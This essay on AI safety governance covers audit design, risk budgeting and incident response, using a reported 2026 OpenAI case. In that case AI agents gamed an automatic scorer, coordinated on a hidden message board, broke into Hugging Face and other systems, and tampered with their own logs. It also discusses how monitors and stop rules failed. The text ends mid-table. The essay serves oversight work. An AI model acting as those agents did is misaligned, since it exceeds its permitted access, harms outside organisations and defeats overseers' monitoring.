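In spring 2026 Anthropic was producing reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks on which its models train, faster than its staff could vet them. Software flagged suspicious tasks, but a person had to judge each one. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company froze all changes to these environments in April for about a month. It rebuilt its review process and asked the people who had made the tasks to test and fix them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as rewards that a model could earn by cheating.

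The freeze stopped the backlog of unchecked tasks from growing and moved the people who had been adding to it over to reviewing. Hiring more reviewers would have taken longer, and the backlog would have kept growing in the meantime.

Also in April, Anthropic's security team began directing a company-wide effort to strengthen defences. Roughly 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers temporarily left model training to work on safeguards. Product teams paused development of most new features, because otherwise many of the engineers would have had two jobs. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, so the move ended when the work was done rather than on a preset date.

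Fortune (2026) confirms that this move started in April, before Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into outside systems during tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported the move together with the company's response to those incidents, so it is easy to mistake it for part of that response. After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier reinforcement learning environments. The company told Axios that it needed the time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its test environments.

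The April effort was large, and most teams had met their criteria by early summer, but Anthropic admits that its monitoring work had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, where the July incidents happened. This is all the company's own account, and without the total number of product engineers, outsiders cannot tell how big a sacrifice 150 of them were. The example is still useful to staff elsewhere because it shows that a security team can get other departments to stop work. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic also expects many of the goals to need people from across the company, so a budget that covers only the safety team would leave these people out.

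Calendar time is the hardest resource to ask for, because executives compare every lost week with what competitors might do in that time. InfoCom, a Greek news site that drew on TechCrunch, reported in December 2026 that OpenAI had complained of the competitive disadvantage of pausing its most capable models without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for its new frontier models by six weeks, and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident. Staff who ask for a delay should first find out what other companies have publicly committed to, since an executive will probably ask.

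### Cost targets at Texas City

A general cost target can damage safety even if nobody chooses to cut a safety item. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid poured out of a vent stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, reported in 2007 that BP had aimed to cut budgets by 25% in 1999 and by another 25% in 2005, although much of the refinery's equipment was in disrepair. The refinery had also reduced training and staffing. Some operators had worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row before the explosion.

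A 25% cost-cutting target applied to every department can still lead to uneven cuts, because managers tend to cut whatever they will miss least this year. Managers at a refinery would notice a drop in fuel production at once, but they might not notice the effects of reduced operator training for years.

BP also appointed an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine its five American refineries. The Baker Panel found that BP had not always provided enough resources for process safety, meaning the prevention of fires, explosions and leaks. The company had interpreted an improving rate of personal injuries, such as those from falls, as a sign that its refineries were safe. The panel did not have enough information to tell whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety to cut costs.

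An AI developer can repeat BP's mistake about injury rates if it tracks complaints about offensive answers. Complaints might fall every month while the company runs fewer tests for rare behaviour that could do great harm.

Texas City is limited evidence because the investigators started from an explosion and worked backwards. Many companies cut their costs by a quarter without an explosion, so the case cannot be used to estimate how much a given cut raises the risk. It does suggest a simple precaution. Before executives agree to an across-the-board cut, each team can list the tests, posts and repairs it would lose, so that the executives know what they are giving up.

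### Why expected losses are a weak argument for rare disasters

Finance departments often ask what a safeguard is worth. The standard answer multiplies the reduction in the probability of a loss by the size of the loss, then subtracts the cost of the safeguard:

net benefit = (probability before − probability after) × loss − cost

Suppose a monitoring system costs $2 million a year and reduces the yearly chance of a $50 million data breach from 10% to 4%. It saves an expected $3 million a year, for an expected net gain of $1 million. This calculation works well here because breaches of this size are common enough for the company, or its insurer, to estimate the percentages.

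This calculation works much less well for a disaster that has never happened. Suppose another safeguard also costs $2 million and halves the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. The expected saving is $5 million. If the true reduction is only a tenth as large, the saving is $500,000 and the safeguard loses money. Ten years of experience at 100 companies probably wouldn't show which figure is right, because the chance of seeing no disaster would be about 90% without the safeguard and 95% with it, even if it did halve the risk. An optimist and a pessimist could each keep using the estimate that suits them.

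The company also doesn't bear the whole loss. If it is worth $20 billion, its shareholders can lose at most $20 billion, however much damage it does to others. For them, the safeguard saves an expected $1 million and costs $2 million. A manager who thinks only of the shareholders would reject the safeguard, even though it saves society an expected $5 million.

The reported cost of a past incident can mislead in the same way. A Fortune headline (2026) put OpenAI's losses from the Hugging Face crisis in the millions, which would justify only a modest budget. That figure leaves out the research delays, which OpenAI describes as a significant cost, and what the agents might have done at a hospital or a bank, which is the most important part of the risk.

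Staff can therefore use expected losses to justify protection against ordinary failures. For rare disasters, they should ask the decision-makers to set a limit on the risk, then work out the cheapest way to stay within it. The invented board paper on the hacking model put the safety team's limit next to the cost of meeting it, so the directors could reject the limit or pay to meet it without first guessing the probability of a catastrophe.

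## What internal and external audits examine

A limit on risk helps only if somebody checks that the company stays within it. The team that has to follow the limit will usually report that it did, and executives who want to launch have little reason to look further. In an audit, someone with no stake in the launch compares the company's promises with its records.

### From a list of risks to a finished repair

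Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, explain how internal auditors usually work and apply the method to AI developers. The auditors first read the company's strategy, its safety policy and its board papers to learn what it is trying to do and how much risk it accepts. They then rank the risks by likelihood and damage. In an invented register that Gomez and colleagues use as an illustration, the theft of a model's weights by a foreign state scores 15, while staff misusing an unreleased model scores 8. (Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief could run them without any safeguards.)

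Next, the auditors list everything they could examine, which they call the audit universe. To build the list, they trace how a risk could turn into harm and mark each point where a control should stop it. For example, a company has several chances to stop a customer from using a model for a cyberattack. Its tests should reveal that the model can hack, its filters should block dangerous answers, its monitoring should detect misuse, and its incident team should contain it. Someone also has to consider these safeguards and the test results before approving the release. The auditors can examine each of these points separately.

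No audit team can cover the whole list in a year, so the head of internal audit, often called the chief audit executive, proposes a plan for the board or one of its committees to approve. The sample plan from Gomez and colleagues gives 100 days to tests for hacking ability, 100 days to the filters and 80 days to incident response. The plan includes incident response partly because it is an "untested capability".

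During fieldwork, auditors check whether each control would work if people followed it, and whether people do follow it. For example, a rule that 20 tests must finish before a release is badly designed if the tests miss the danger they are meant to detect, and it isn't being followed if the company releases after only 16 have finished.

The auditors report their findings to management and the board. Each finding comes with a rating, a recommendation, management's response, and the name of the person who will fix the problem. For example, auditors might find that investigators cannot reconstruct an incident because the company deleted the conversation under its normal retention rules. They would then recommend keeping flagged conversations for longer, perhaps 90 days. The auditors should close the finding only when they have evidence that the problem is fixed. They can ask to see a flagged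 conversation from 80 days ago, which would be stronger evidence than a manager's email saying that the setting was changed.

### How scope limits what an audit can find

Suppose the engineer's company has released a model while four required tests were still running. The company may hold a valid security certificate, because an outside auditor confirmed that it controls who can access its systems. An outside evaluator may also have measured the model's hacking ability accurately. Neither result would reveal the broken rule, because nobody compared when the last test finished with when someone approved the release. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that existing outside checks of AI developers covered compliance with the developers' own safety frameworks.

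An audit can also be right about what it examined and still give a false picture of the company. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call this an abstraction error and describe several ways it can happen. A developer runs many models at once, so a good result for its best-known product may reveal little about a riskier research model. An audit limited to released models, for example, would have missed the main model in the Hugging Face break-in. The product itself may change a week after the audit if someone connects a new tool or loosens a filter. Strong security around the public product achieves little if a thief can copy the weights from the training computers.

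Gomez and colleagues divide audits of AI developers into three levels:

| Level | What the auditors examine | How fast findings go stale | Cost | Friction with releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Whether tests reveal dangerous abilities and safeguards block harmful answers | Fast | High | High |
| Surrounding systems | Access controls, logs, monitoring and incident response | Moderately fast | Medium | Medium |
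| Governance | Who decides, who can object, and whether decisions follow the rules | Slowly | Low | Low |

Model audits examine the danger most directly, but few people have the skills to do them, and a new way of getting round the safeguards can make their findings obsolete. Audits of the surrounding systems use methods that IT auditors already know. They can show whether the company would notice someone getting round a safeguard, but not how often such attempts succeed.

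Governance audits are cheap because they rely mostly on interviews and documents, but a company can pass one while its technical controls fail. In 2017, Equifax, a credit reporting company, had risk registers and incident policies, but attackers exploited a known software flaw it had not fixed. Gomez and colleagues consider combining all three levels of audit the most reliable approach and the most expensive.

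The ratings are judgements, since no developer has published figures to test them against. An employee can still use them to decide where to start. A governance audit is the easiest to ask for, and the documents it examines should show whether the company skipped a release rule. If it did, the auditors have a reason to look at the systems and the model next.

### What a clean sample proves

Auditors often check only a sample of records. Suppose a developer requires a manager's approval before anyone can copy a model's weights, and staff made 5,000 requests last year. An auditor picks 59 at random and finds a valid approval for each.

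If 5% of all requests had lacked approval, each request she picked would have had a 95% chance of being in order. The chance that all 59 were in order would have been:

0.95^59 ≈ 0.05

If the breach rate had been about 5%, the auditor would have had roughly a one-in-20 chance of drawing a sample with no breaches, and a higher rate would have made that even less likely. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 5%.

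A 5% limit still allows for up to 250 unapproved requests among the 5,000. If the true rate were 2%, or 100 requests, a sample of 59 would still contain no unapproved requests about 30% of the time. To lower the limit to 1%, the auditor would need a sample of 299 requests, all of them approved. A single unapproved copy could be enough for a theft, so for this control the company should have software check all 5,000 requests.

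The calculation also assumes that the sample is random and the records are complete. The result means very little if the security team chooses the 59 requests, or if someone can copy the weights without leaving a record.

Major releases are too rare for this method. A developer with six a year would need almost ten years to reach 59, and by then its staff, rules and models would have changed. The auditor can check last year's records for all six, but even if she finds no breaches, that result is compatible with an underlying breach rate of up to 39%, because 0.61^6 is also about 0.05.

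An auditor should examine each release closely rather than rely on percentages. If the last test finished ten minutes before approval, the release followed the rule that tests must finish first, but the auditor would want to know whether anyone had read the result.

### Who does the audit, how often and with what access

A company can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm to do all the work, or have an internal head of audit who brings in specialists when needed. Employees know the systems and can examine confidential information without it leaving the company. But outsiders may not trust their conclusions, and someone who recently moved from the safety team could be auditing controls she designed.

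An outside audit firm can start quickly and looks more independent than an in-house team, but the company must share more sensitive material with it. The firm may also want to sell the company consulting services. Monzo, a British online bank, began with a fully outsourced audit team in 2018 and had moved most of the work in-house by 2024.

Gomez and colleagues think AI developers would get the most flexibility from an internal head of audit who works with outside specialists. The head of audit can keep the most sensitive evidence inside the company and share only what the specialists need. Both sides have to agree on who is responsible for each finding, or neither may follow up on it.

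In most industries, auditors examine high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models appear about every 110 days, so three could come out between two annual audits. Quarterly audits would keep up better, but each takes weeks and leaves the safety staff who answer the auditors' questions less time for testing.

Gomez and colleagues suggest annual audits for governance, more frequent ones after serious incidents or for the fastest-changing risks, and automated checks for records such as access logs. A focused review of a new problem can take six to eight weeks. They also recommend updating the audit plan during the year, which requires few resources because it mostly takes the head of audit's own time.

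Auditors' access determines how much they can conclude. Policies and organisation charts show what a company intends, and procedures show how it plans to do it. Auditors need interviews and incident records to learn what people actually do, and they need logs, test results and sometimes access to the model itself to learn whether a technical control works.

Companies can limit the risk of sharing such material. OpenAI gave Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, access to the hidden reasoning of two models for a fixed period and restricted how much Apollo could request. Auditors can also work in a computing environment that prevents them from removing data. If a company still refuses access, the auditors should state what they could not examine and offer only limited assurance.

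### The case for an internal audit team

Schuett argues that frontier developers need a permanent internal audit team, partly because their own model evaluations can mislead them. A developer may never test for a dangerous ability, and lab results may not carry over to the real world. The people who built the model may also play down a worrying result, and a model capable of deception might behave well only during tests. An auditor could ask how the team chose its tests, sit in when it discusses the results and challenge convenient interpretations.

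Similar incentives affect safety policies. If a policy requires a pause when safeguards are inadequate, the people involved have a strong reason to find them adequate, because pausing is expensive. They may follow the wording of the policy without achieving its purpose.

The board would gain a second source of information, because the head of internal audit would tell directors how far they can trust the chief risk officer's estimate of how large a risk is. Directors can also receive too many reports from compliance staff, security auditors and outside evaluators. Schuett calls the result "assurance fatigue" and gives internal auditors the job of coordinating the reports and pointing out what none of them covers.

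He cites studies from other industries that link internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. Most of these findings are associations, so they have the same weakness as the studies of banks and hospitals.

Internal audit also slows a company down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4 in 2023, and Schuett thinks auditors might have found flaws that delayed the release by further weeks or months. Someone who proposes an audit should admit that it may delay a launch. Qualified auditors are also scarce, because few people know both auditing and frontier AI. Because senior management can capture internal auditors, Schuett recommends using external auditors as well. But external auditors can lose their independence too, particularly when the company they examine chooses and pays them.

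### Two experiments on independent checks

The Indian state of Gujarat required factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested an alternative there in a two-year experiment with 473 factories. About half continued to hire their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year the auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

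Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot), but independent measurements put the true figure at 59%. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. The factories they visited also polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average, with the largest reductions among the worst polluters.

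The experiment changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, so it cannot show how much each change contributed. The same approach would also be harder to apply to AI audits. A second technician can check a reading by measuring the same chimney again, but two experts may disagree on whether a safeguard is "adequate". There are also so few frontier developers and qualified auditors that random assignment would have few possible pairings to choose from.

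Central payment and repeated checks are easier to copy. A company's audit committee could choose the auditor and pay her from its own budget, so that the head of the audited team has no say. A second team could then repeat a fifth of the tests without telling the auditor in advance which ones. This is weaker than what the researchers did in Gujarat, because the company would still be paying for its own audit.

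David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) studied whether inspections make workplaces safer. California's workplace safety agency had randomly picked some sites in dangerous industries to inspect. The researchers compared 409 of these with 409 similar sites that the agency could have picked but did not. Injury rates fell by 9.4% and injury costs by 26% at the inspected sites, with no detectable loss of jobs or sales.

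This study is good evidence that outside checks can reduce harm without seriously damaging a business. But government inspectors can impose fines and a consultant hired by an AI developer cannot, so the study supports inspections backed by penalties more strongly than voluntary audits. Workplace injuries are also common enough for researchers to detect a 9.4% drop, whereas nobody could measure a similar drop in kinds of AI disaster that have never happened.

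### Outside reviews of AI developers

Anthropic's yearly outside review is a compliance review, which examines whether a developer follows its own safety policy. By May 2025, G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi, had also committed to compliance reviews. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these from adequacy reviews, which examine whether the policy and its implementation are good enough. A company with a weak policy can pass a compliance review every year.

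Homewood and colleagues compare several kinds of reviewer. Large accounting firms know how to conduct reviews and protect secrets but know little about frontier AI. Evaluators such as METR have the opposite strengths. The paper therefore suggests pairing the two, though the company must then make clear who is responsible for the result.

Vague wording can make a policy impossible to audit. Anthropic's policy stated that the company "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions, so the company would comply whether or not it consulted anyone. Homewood and colleagues suggest stating the conditions under which the company must consult an expert. A reviewer can turn the policy into a list of controls and check each one. Employees may hide problems from reviewers as well as from managers, so reviewers should interview them in private.

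In the lightest version that Homewood and colleagues describe, the company discloses only that a review took place, not whether it passed, and delays nothing if the result is bad. In a more ambitious version, the company publishes the overall result and holds off on certain actions until it complies in a few key areas.

Brundage and colleagues propose broader audits that cover the developer's promises and practices, with four levels of assurance. A level 1 audit takes a few weeks to a few months, covers one system and relies heavily on what the company provides. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by AI among the first examples.

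At level 2, auditors spend months at the company. They repeat some of its internal tests, interview staff in several departments, and read release checklists, escalation logs and decision records. This is the lowest level at which they would probably notice the engineer's four unfinished tests. Audits at levels 3 and 4 are meant to catch deliberate deception, but they are not yet feasible.

The paper recommends level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. It projected that level 2 would become practical in the first half of 2026. Several of its contributors work for organisations that test AI models and would benefit from more demand for audits, but their description of existing practice is hard to dismiss. At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and their assessments could go out of date with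 the next update.

Evaluators who work inside a company could notice such changes as they happen. In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Dario Amodei called for embedded third-party evaluators and committed Anthropic to having them. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. The voluntary White House accord from that month also includes an outside auditor.

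Embedded evaluators would miss a broken release rule if they could test models but not read the release records. They also need a way to report to the board or the public without permission from the executives they work beside. After a year in the same office, they may start to share their colleagues' assumptions, so the outside organisation should replace them regularly.

State legislators have also considered outside audits, in bills including Illinois's SB 315. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models and would give certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. If developers could choose their certifier, they might look for a lenient one, much as Gujarat's factories could. AB 1405, introduced in California the same year, would create a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct.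 The register would make bad auditors easier to identify but wouldn't require companies to hire good ones.

Some companies that call for restraint may also resist mandatory audits. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Alex Bores, a New York legislator and industry critic, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat audit proposals in Massachusetts and other states.

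### Whether audits only make companies look safe

An audit can give a company credibility it has not earned. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, write that internal auditing "easily becomes safety-washing", and they also distrust standards written by the industry. Schuett gives their concern some support by listing good publicity among the benefits for the first developer to set up an audit team. He also acknowledges the concern that a company can care more about being seen to have an audit than about what the auditors do. The concern is well founded, since audits in Gujarat had produced reassuring reports about factories that mostly exceeded the pollution limit.

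Manheim and colleagues propose an independent board that sets and updates standards for AI audits, as similar bodies do in aviation and accounting. They point out that an audit standard suited to ChatGPT in 2022 would have been completely insufficient by the end of 2023, because the models and the ways of using them had changed. They want auditors to examine both a company's finished models and how it develops them.

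Brundage and colleagues favour a body that supervises auditors and can withdraw their accreditation, modelled on the one that oversees company auditors in the United States. They would also introduce waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and look for ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on their clients. They concede that financial auditing still has conflicts of interest despite similar reforms.

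Internal audit reports go to the board, and directors have little use for a reassuring report that turns out to be wrong. A confidential list of failures can help them more than a public certificate, but only if they read it and insist that the failures be fixed.

The objection is strongest when a company chooses the auditor and the scope, then publishes only that it passed, and much weaker when the report lists the failed controls and everything the auditors could not examine. Staff can get a rough idea of which kind of audit their company has by asking whether one has ever delayed its work by a week or forced it to change a decision.

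### How staff can widen an audit

An audit team has to justify its plan to the board, so it may welcome a well-prepared suggestion. The engineer could write to the head of internal audit about two months before the board approves the plan. The known breach should go through the company's reporting channel at once, but an audit could establish whether it was part of a pattern. Her request might look like this, again with invented details:

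> Our safety policy requires 20 tests to finish before each release. I found no audit of this rule in the past three years. Could you compare the time each test finished with the time of the release decision, for every release since January last year? The test system and the release checklist record these times. I expect the comparison to take about ten days.

The request doesn't accuse anyone, and the auditors can check every statement in it. Evidence that nobody has tested a control is often easier to find than evidence that the control has failed, and it is a legitimate reason for an audit. Ten days is also modest compared with the 280 days in Gomez and colleagues' sample plan.

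She should leave the conclusions to the auditors. Since her own team runs the tests, she can explain the records but should not choose which ones the auditors examine. If the audit plan is already full, she can ask for a short review during the year or suggest postponing a less urgent audit.

Extending an existing audit may be easier than starting a new one. Suppose that every year a security auditor samples requests for access to customer data. An employee could ask the company to include requests for access to unreleased model weights and to the computers on which it tests AI agents. The auditor already has a method and knows whom to ask, so adding these systems should cost less than auditing them separately.

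Banks' rules for model risk are a useful precedent for auditing AI. Model risk is the risk of losses from relying on a faulty model or misusing a sound one. In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and another banking regulator issued guidance that asked banks to keep an inventory of their models and have people who did not build a model validate it. The guidance also covered models that banks had bought. The regulators expected "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with enough knowledge, independence and influence to get a model changed. Internal auditors check whether this process works.

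The regulators had models such as credit scores in mind. A bank can check credit scores against the loans that later went unpaid, but there is no such simple test for a chatbot's answers. An analyst at a bank could still propose that the inventory include an AI system that drafts lending decisions, so that the existing validators and auditors have to review it. She should first check whether her regulator's current guidance covers generative AI. If it does not, the bank can extend its own policy.

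An AI developer could start with just the inventory, which would list every model that staff or automated agents can run, including research models the company never plans to release. Each entry would include the person responsible and the date of the last independent check. Auditors could then choose from the whole list instead of examining only the models that management shows them.

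## How a company detects, stops and learns from incidents

An inventory of models helps auditors plan their next quarter but is less useful for responding to an urgent alert. If an alert at 5 a.m. on a Sunday suggests that an AI agent has started probing computers outside its test, the company's response depends on who is on duty, what their instructions allow, and whether they can reach someone who understands the alert.

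### From the first alert to a repair that lasts

Staff have to detect a problem, classify it, escalate it, stop the activity, investigate, disclose what happened and correct the cause. Some weeks later, someone should check that the correction still works.

The stages don't always come in that order. An agent can do a lot of damage while people debate how to classify an incident, so it is often better to stop the agent first and classify the incident afterwards. The final check is the easiest to skip, because by then everyone involved has other work.

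A severity level is a grade that determines who must hear about an event, how soon, and what has to stop. Companies often grade incidents by the damage done, which suits website outages. It suits AI agents badly, because an agent that gets onto the internet and does nothing harmful there would receive a low grade, although the same failure could end very differently a week later. An AI developer could instead grade events mainly by what the model managed to reach, as in this invented scale:

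| Level | What happened | Who hears, and how soon | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A safeguard failed, but the model stayed in its own test environment | Team lead, the same day | Nothing, but a named person owns the repair |
| 2 | The model got out of its environment but not out of the company, or models communicated without permission | Safety and security staff on call, within 30 minutes | The run |
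| 3 | The model reached an outside system without permission | Heads of safety and security, within an hour | The run and all similar runs |
| 4 | The model damaged an outside system or took private data, or staff cannot stop it | Chief executive and the board's safety committee, at once | Every run of that model |

The authority to stop a run is most useful when the person on call has it and doesn't need to wake an executive first. A needless stop wastes some hours of computing, whereas a mistaken restart can harm people outside the company, so it makes sense to let one person stop a run but to require two teams to agree before restarting it.

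### Why near misses matter

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as an agent reaching the internet, exploring it and leaving. Near misses are more common than disasters and often expose the same weaknesses, so a company can learn from them before anyone gets hurt.

People tend to draw the wrong lesson from near misses, though. In a study published in 2008, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked participants, some of whom worked for NASA, to judge the manager of an imaginary space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and well above the one whose mission failed. An on-call engineer who sees that an agent's excursion did no harm may likewise conclude that the safeguards worked.

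### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI had several such warnings in 2026 before its agents broke into Hugging Face. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

| Date | What staff knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled July's outage did not know about the message board or grasp its significance |
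| 27 June | An alert led responders to agents scanning the research network during a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software service | OpenAI took the service offline, then repaired and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | The repairs were in place | Hacking tests resumed |
| 8–13 July | No alert reached the people running the tests | Agents got back onto the internet and, from 11 July, into Hugging Face |
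| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual account activity | Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
| 20–21 July | Evidence connected the agents to the break-in | OpenAI told Hugging Face, then the public |

Staff noticed something wrong three times before the intrusion, so detection was only part of the problem. The people who saw the message board in May and the people who repaired the server in July each knew only part of what was happening. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* acknowledges that the company at first understood the incident mainly as a security issue.

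That assumption affects what counts as a repair. If a human intruder gets into a server, rebuilding it and changing the passwords may be enough to keep them out. OpenAI rebuilt the server, but the same models then went back to the same tests with the same reasons to cheat, and the agents were back online about a day after the tests resumed. OpenAI later found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board came from those 198.

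OpenAI already had separate plans for AI safety incidents and cybersecurity incidents, both described in its Frontier Governance Framework. The safety plan includes severity grades and a route for employees to escalate concerns. An agent that misbehaves by hacking falls under both plans, so each team can reasonably assume that the other is handling it.

By 23 July, OpenAI had reported that all work with this family of research models was shut down, but on 29 July staff found another version still running.

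### Applying a simple stop rule

Suppose OpenAI had followed this rule: any unauthorised external access stops the run until a second team agrees to restart it.

The rule would clearly have applied in late May, when an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission. It would probably have stopped a training run rather than the later hacking tests. That could still have mattered, because the agents that rebuilt the message board in July ran on a model that had trained while the first board and the internet access were available.

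The rule might not have applied on 27 June, because the alert concerned scanning inside OpenAI's own network and the responders may not have known about the earlier internet access. The same is true of 5 July. If the rule covered any unauthorised access beyond a run's own environment, it would have applied on both dates, and a second team would have had to approve the restart on 7 July. Someone from the alignment team could then have asked what the agents had been writing to each other. Neither version of the rule would have helped on 8 July, because nobody noticed that the agents were online.

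The broader rule would therefore have caused three stops before the break-in. If each had lasted three days, the affected runs would have lost nine days in total, compared with the two weeks that OpenAI paused training after the break-in.

That comparison favors the rule because it leaves out stops that would have prevented nothing. *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing* (Grande, 2026) reports that California's attorney general alleges OpenAI's agents were behind at least 80 other cyber incidents. If the rule had stopped a run for two days after each of 80 incidents, OpenAI would have lost 160 days of running time. For a company with 100 runs going at once over 200 days (20,000 run-days), that is 0.8%. The cost would depend on which runs stopped, since two days of a flagship training run cost far more than two days of a small experiment.

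The mistake of 27 June also looks more obvious now than it could have that day. The agents were taking a hacking test, so responders had reason to expect some hacking. They had probably seen alerts that turned out to be harmless, though outsiders don't know how many. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who learn how a historical conflict ended rate that ending as more likely than people who don't know it do. A fixed rule helps because the person on call doesn't have to predict how an incident will turn out.

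### What OpenAI changed and what outsiders examined

In its technical report, OpenAI promises to add a procedure for misaligned models to its incident plan. The company will define which behaviours require escalation at each level of severity, and how staff handle alerts from software and from colleagues. It will also specify which teams must take part, and who may pause an activity, isolate systems, coordinate how affected parties are notified and approve a restart. If OpenAI does specify who holds these powers, people should no longer have to guess whether on-call staff are giving advice or making the decision.

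OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after monitoring detects worrying activity. Responders to the most severe alerts then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so an agent could keep running for up to an hour. The company is working on software that would end a test automatically if nobody responds.

Some of these plans have since become practice. OpenAI now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026) reports that OpenAI moved a quarter of its product engineers to security work. Both claims come from OpenAI, and neither shows whether on-call engineers will stop the next suspicious run.

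OpenAI's first announcement placed its review under the oversight of the board's Safety and Security Committee (OpenAI, 2026). The company also asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate independently. Three investigators worked at OpenAI for six days in total, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

Investigators of the attack on Hugging Face found about 1,200 agents that had exchanged some 70,000 messages, and about 700 of these agents joined the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The agents also tried to tamper with the logs of their own actions. Incident teams rely on those logs, so a developer needs to keep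 a copy that its models cannot change.

The investigators focused mostly on 7 to 13 July. OpenAI defined this period as in scope, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). The period begins on the day the tests resumed, so it excludes the observations in May, the advice of 27 June and the repairs of early July. As a result, the investigation explains the agents' behaviour much better than the company's.

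OpenAI's own report covers those earlier dates, but it does not explain why on-call staff thought the test could continue or identify who approved the restart. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the report contains essentially no reasoning by OpenAI employees. Forlini adds that OpenAI left out the exact instructions it gave the agents. The company has a fair reason to protect its engineers, who may otherwise hide their next mistake, but it could publish their reasoning without their names.

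One reader of the investigators' report on the forum LessWrong wanted OpenAI to give a neutral party the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has. That US agency investigates transport accidents and decides for itself what to examine. METR has also called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the company's investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

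### Telling people outside the company

In early September, outside researchers described another incident that OpenAI had not made public. They had found roughly 17,000 posts by AI agents on a nearly abandoned German wiki, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI confirmed its role the next day and promised a policy on reporting misaligned behaviour.

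OpenAI published its policy for disclosing safety incidents on 16 September, along with six further incidents. Any employee can flag a case, and senior safety and alignment staff decide whether to investigate. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that OpenAI will publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, often those involving other organisations, take longer, and legal or security duties can delay the release of details. An employee who thinks the company is wrong to keep an incident private can appeal to senior leadership.

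The policy also covers near misses, because OpenAI doesn't require an incident to have harmed anyone, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* (2026). The policy's main weakness is that executives decide the final appeal, and they have the most to lose from an embarrassing disclosure. The board's Safety and Security Committee would be more independent.

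Warning the victim of an incident is also a separate task from publishing it. In June an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for health statistics and read non-public files. OpenAI discovered this in August but told the government only on 10 September, by email to a public mailbox. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* quotes OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, admitting that the company should have been much faster. In October he promised that OpenAI would alert affected organisations in Singapore as soon as it was confident about an incident, but he set no deadline.

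A company that waits until it is confident before notifying others may take weeks. It could instead send a short first notice, marked as unconfirmed, within 24 hours of finding credible signs of an incident. The recipient could then change its passwords while the investigation continues, and would lose an hour or two if the alarm were false.

California also claims in its lawsuit that OpenAI admitted more than 80 incidents to investigators but made only 27 public, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, which cites NBC News. Altman rejects the state's account of what happened, and no court has ruled on it.

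### What the law requires companies to report

California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice both set deadlines, but for different events.

| | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
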